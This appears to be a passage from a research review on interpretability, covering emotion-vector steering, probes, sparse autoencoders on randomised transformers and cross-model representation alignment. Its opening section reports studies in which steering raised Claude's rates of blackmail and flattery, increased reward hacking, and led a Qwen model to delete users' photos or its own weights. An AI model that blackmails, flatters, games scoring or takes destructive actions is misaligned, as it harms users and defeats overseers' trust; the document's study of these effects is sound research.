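Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Static word vectors produce no behaviour, so a static baseline cannot account for the results of steering. According to Barenholtz, steering with emotion vectors changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattered users. Keeman reports that the vector for "desperate" increased reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

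Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models with the pain direction on neutral prompts. As they increased the steering strength, the models' output moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. They then gave a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters a choice between two buttons. The table shows how often it chose the harmful one.

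| Harmful button and alternative | No steering (%) | Random direction (%) | Fear (%) | Sadness (%) | Pain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |

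In a further test, at most five of 100 random directions matched the pain direction on any of these four choices. Ferrara also found the difference between pain and sadness in the released version of the same model, without the fine-tuning. That version deleted the photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80% of trials under pain and 29% under sadness.

The direction therefore affects what the model does, but this does not establish that the direction is a concept of pain, let alone a state of pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button for both on 52% of prompts. When the alternative did nothing, the steered model chose a button promising to relieve its pain 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. They interpret the results as a disruption of harm avoidance and found no sign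 that the model seeks relief.

These experiments also do not show that the direction guides behaviour when nobody amplifies it. Without steering, the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials in 140 conversations where users insulted or dismissed it. Removing the direction from the models left their replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 cases. Tagliabue and colleagues note that this second result is weak evidence, because the models' original replies showed no distress that the removal could have reduced.

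Ferrara's main experiment also tests whether a model uses information that a probe can decode. He added the pain direction to Qwen2.5-32B during neutral tasks, then asked the model whether anything had changed. It named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly just before the model answered. The probe's success is unsurprising because Ferrara had added the direction, but the model did not use it in its reports.

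Steering could also test the word-association explanation directly. A regression from static vectors to activations, like the one Barenholtz fitted for place names, would split the pain direction into a part that static vectors predict and a remainder. Steering with each part separately, at the same strength, would show whether the associations alone can make a model delete the photos.

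## Transformers with randomised weights and retained embeddings

Language models such as Llama-2 and Claude learn their embedding tables in the same training run as the layers above, without using static vectors such as GloVe. The random-embedding control for sentence encoders removed the effect of an earlier task, which these models don't have. To find out what a language model's own training contributed, researchers therefore have to alter the model itself.

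### What the table contains

By the end of training, the embedding table contains information about both meaning and grammar. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the embeddings of RoBERTa-base, which has 50,265 tokens with 768 numbers each, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. They inspected each cluster by hand, set aside 74 that contained mostly symbols or word fragments, or only a handful of tokens, and listed 67 others as clear cases of shared meaning. One contains "Germany", "Spain" and "Italy", another has years such as 1978 and 1970, and a third has parts of the body. The clusters also reflect grammar. Four contain only words ending in "-ed", and the words at the centre of one of these include "destroyed", "arrested" and "attacked".

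Grindrod and Grindrod wrote the descriptions after seeing the clusters, and some are loose, so 67 is a rough count. But the clusters are enough to show that the table already holds some meaning. A probe on this table could probably decode tense, and something about places and dates, before any attention takes place.

During training, the gradients that update the embedding table pass through the layers above it. The table's contents therefore depend partly on those layers, so the table is not a separate source of information as GloVe is.

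### Ways to randomise a trained model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained Pythia models with three random versions of each. Pythia's developers had published the models' weights from before training, known as step 0.

| Random version | Embedding table | Layers above | What the trained model's lead over it measures |
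|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Original random values | Original random values | Everything that training changed |
| All weights re-randomised | Random, at the trained scale | Random, at the trained scale | What training did beyond setting the scale of the weights |
| All but the embeddings re-randomised | Trained | Random, at the trained scale | What the layers above the table learned |

Heap and colleagues re-randomised weight matrices by drawing new values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. Training can change the size of the weights considerably, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer. On several standard measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step 0 model was. A trained model's advantage over the step 0 model may therefore come partly from the size of its weights.

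The last version in the table also keeps the trained output matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions. This version is the transformer counterpart of Tenney and colleagues' ELMo with random context layers. Comparing it with the fully re-randomised model shows what the trained embeddings contribute when the layers above them are random. The embeddings may contribute more with the layers they were trained with, so this comparison may not capture their full effect.

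The fourth combination, trained layers over a random embedding table, is harder to build. The trained layers were fitted to one particular table and would mostly fail with another, so one would have to train a new model with its random table frozen from the start.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues studied these models with sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. For an activation x, it computes

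z = TopK(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned vectors, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept that the model represents, which they could then find without choosing a property and labelling data for it, as a probe requires. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per dimension and set k to 32. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so its autoencoders have 262,144 latents, of which at most 32 are active at any token.

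There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers automate the work. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and gave Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, passages in which each latent was active. Llama wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, then used it to predict whether the latent was active on marked tokens in further passages. The score is the AUC of these predictions, where guessing gives 0.5.

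Heap and colleagues also needed a control that should fail. They kept all the trained weights but gave each token new random noise as its input vector every time it occurred, so "bank" never had the same vector twice. This control is much harsher than the random-embedding control for sentence encoders, which still gave each word a single vector.

The experiments covered five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the paper's plots of average scores, the curves for the trained and random models lie far closer to each other than to the control's. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text, or changing their size, did not alter the pattern. The paper also shows two randomly chosen latents for each layer studied. In layers 0 and 4 of Pythia-6.9B, these score between 0.84 and 0.99 for the trained model and between 0.46 and 0.57 for the control.

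If a model that has never learned from text produces latents that are about as easy to explain as a trained model's, the score is not evidence that training produced them. The trained embedding table does not account for the random models' scores, because the models with a random table also did well. Every version except the control has a consistent vector for each token.

In the printed examples, two latents from the random models respond to a particular token regardless of what it means in the passage. One, in layer 20 of the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation describes nouns for people or bodies with authority over something, which does not fit these examples. The other, in layer 28 of the randomised model that retains trained embeddings, activates on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and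 the surname Dovlatov.

Token identity could survive so many random layers because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the token's original vector remains part of the sum. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and an autoencoder with 262,144 latents has room for several latents per token. This may also be why the trained embedding table makes so little difference to the score, since "France" and "Spain" can each get their own latent even when their vectors are similar.

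Heap and colleagues consider two more general explanations. One is that the input vectors are already sums of a few features out of many, a structure known as superposition, and that random layers preserve it. If x = Fs, where F is a matrix of feature directions and only a few entries of s are large, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WF)s

Random layers change the directions of the features, but the same few stay active, so an autoencoder can find them again. The other explanation is that random layers create some of this structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial superposed data and Gaussian noise through a small untrained network, and the two outputs were almost equally easy to reconstruct from a few latents. Passing GloVe vectors through such a network also made them easier to reconstruct this way. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters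 more in transformers.

### Where the trained models differ

The scores do not measure how complex a latent is. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as more tokens share the activation. Average entropy rises with depth in the trained models but stays low in the random models, so the random models' latents remain tied to one or a few tokens in every layer.

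The latents shown for the trained Pythia-6.9B follow this pattern. Their entropies are between 0.01 and 0.23 in layers 0 and 4, and between 0.42 and 0.74 in layers 24 and 28. Their explanation scores fall over the same layers, to between 0.63 and 0.80. So the latents that depend most on training are often the hardest to explain, and a higher average score may simply mean that more latents are trivial.

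High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, however, because the control also has consistently high entropy, and its latents have no pattern to explain. The trained models differ in having some latents with both high entropy and a good explanation. One in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64 and an explanation score of 0.90, activates on the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. In the random models, explanations tend to get worse as a latent's activity spreads over more tokens.

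Entropy can also miss learned information. A latent active on "bank" only in passages about rivers would have an entropy of zero, even though it would have to draw on the rest of the passage. Detecting this would require comparing the latent's activity on the same token in different contexts, as researchers do when they probe ambiguous words.

### How far the result reaches

The first version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". In the version presented at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues make the narrower claim that good average scores do not by themselves show that latents reflect learned computation. They add that autoencoders may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. Researchers at Anthropic had found in 2023 that the latents of a one-layer transformer became much less interpretable when its weights were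 random, so the similarity between trained and random transformers does not hold for every model and method.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found the same weakness using a trained transformer and autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were held at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Probes that took their latents as inputs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Chanin's audit of the standard test suite for autoencoders, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found that two of the suite's measures failed several checks. The similar scores in Heap and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect the measures more than the transformers.

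### Training only the embeddings

A trained embedding table may look less useful than it is when the layers above it are random, because it was fitted to different layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) instead kept a transformer's layers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output matrix, so the embeddings could adapt to those random layers.

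The experiments used two-layer transformers on four tasks. The first is adding two numbers modulo 199, tested on pairs not seen in training. In the second, the model reads a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" and must answer "2", the value that followed the earlier "b". The third is adding two ten-digit numbers, and the fourth is deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers over ten random initialisations. Width is the length of the model's vectors.

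| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | Only output trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 1.3 | 100 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Looking up a value | 100 | 7.5 | 100 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 100 | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

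With wide enough vectors, the random layers were sufficient for all four tasks. The attention formula suggests how this is possible. How strongly position i attends to position j depends on

xᵢᵀMxⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and M is a product of two weight matrices. Here M is random and fixed, but training can choose the vectors so that the product is large for the right pairs. With 1,024 dimensions there are many directions to choose from, and with 16 there are few.

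The trained embeddings made the random layers behave like trained ones. In the lookup task, attention in the first layer linked each value to the marker before it, and attention in the second layer linked the final marker to its value. Fully trained transformers solve such tasks the same way. In modular addition, the number embeddings formed circles, similar to the periodic components in GPT-2's embedding table.

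The last column of the table is the most relevant to probing, because training only the output matrix on top of random embeddings and random layers amounts to fitting a linear probe to an untrained transformer. On modular addition, this fitted 48% of the training pairs but got only 0.4% of new pairs right, which is about chance. Random layers of the same kind add perfectly when they receive suitable embeddings, so the low score doesn't show that an untrained transformer contributes nothing to modular addition, or that a trained one must have learned the whole computation in its layers. A probe on an untrained network measures what the probe can read from it with random embeddings, which may be much less than the layers can compute from better ones.

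So the middle layers may carry out a computation without having learned it. The lookup task requires attention between positions, which an embedding table alone cannot provide, yet training left the attention weights unchanged. This does not show that ordinary language models acquire their abilities the same way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the same mechanisms or entirely different ones.

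Zhong and Andreas's other experiments suggest that the middle layers have to learn a good deal when a task involves many arbitrary facts. In one, a transformer of width 128 had to memorise a random number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. It memorised 80.5% of them with full training and 4.5% with embedding training. Full training also stored more per trainable weight (2.9 bits, against 0.4 for embedding training), so the number of trainable weights does not fully explain the difference. These figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that input embeddings can hold much of a model's "knowledge".

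They also trained models on simple children's stories. With random layers of width 512, the loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the best fully trained models. These losses mean that the correct next token typically got a probability of 7% from the random model and 26% from the best trained ones. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well as the random one, with a fourteenth as many trainable weights. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower." A model can learn some of that grammar without middle layers, because an input embedding table connected directly to an output matrix can learn which words tend to follow which.

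Zhong and Andreas attribute both the successes and the failures to the number of dimensions a task needs. The embeddings keep the model's vectors near a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function. In the story models, ten directions out of 512 accounted for 30% to 32% of the variance after each random layer, compared with 18% to 27% after each trained one. When a random transformer had to imitate a smaller random transformer, its error rose sharply as the smaller one's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

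Recalling the locations of thousands of places or people's dates of death is more like memorising pairs than doing modular addition. Random layers over a good embedding table therefore seem unlikely to match Llama-2's upper layers on probes for these facts, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Real and scrambled contexts

Comparing language models gives evidence of what trained layers add to static word meaning. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 300 words in fixed sentences such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving w", where w is the word, and recorded each word's vector at every layer.

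Vectors from two models are not directly comparable, because their dimensions have no common meaning. Hu and colleagues instead made a table for each model of how similar every word's vector is to every other's, and compared the tables. If K and L are the tables of two models, their alignment is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures, roughly, how far the entries of two tables vary together. The result works much like a correlation. It is 1 if both models arrange the words in the same way, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. For most pairs of models it stayed above 0.7 through nearly all layers.

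Hu and colleagues used two controls to test whether word statistics explain this agreement. They compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, and they randomly shuffled words across all the sentences, which keeps the tokens and positions but destroys the meaning of the context. The alignment between language models in real contexts was higher than in either control at every layer, and the gap between real and scrambled contexts grew with depth.

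The scrambled-context result is the stronger evidence that the layers above the embedding tables matter. Both conditions use the same words and the same trained embedding tables, so the tables alone cannot produce the difference. But as with nonsense sentences, some of the drop may come from layers that work poorly on unfamiliar input.

The comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe is harder to interpret. Two language models have similar architectures and train on similar text, which could make them align more closely with each other than with a static embedding, even on information that all of them contain. Hu and colleagues do not report the alignment between Word2Vec and GloVe, which would show how closely two static embeddings agree. A language model's vectors may also contain everything in Word2Vec plus much other information, which would lower their alignment with Word2Vec.

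Hu and colleagues also measured how far a context moves each word,

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r(w, τ) is the word's vector in context τ and τ₀ is the neutral sentence "Thinking of the following concept: w". For a static embedding this difference is always zero, so no such baseline can reproduce the result. They predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, with weights taken from a second model according to how similarly the words moved there. The predictions were clearly better than with shuffled weights. Different models therefore agree to some extent on which words a context affects in similar ways.

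An untrained transformer also moves a word's representation when the context changes, and Hu and colleagues did not test one. But there is no obvious reason for these movements to be similar across untrained models with independent random weights. The agreement also seems to increase with ability. Across 16 models, alignment with the movements in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at only 0.31 with model size. However, five of the 16 belong to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a model's ability from the quality of its training data. Randomising the layers above each model's own trained embedding table would show how much of the agreement the tables alone can produce.
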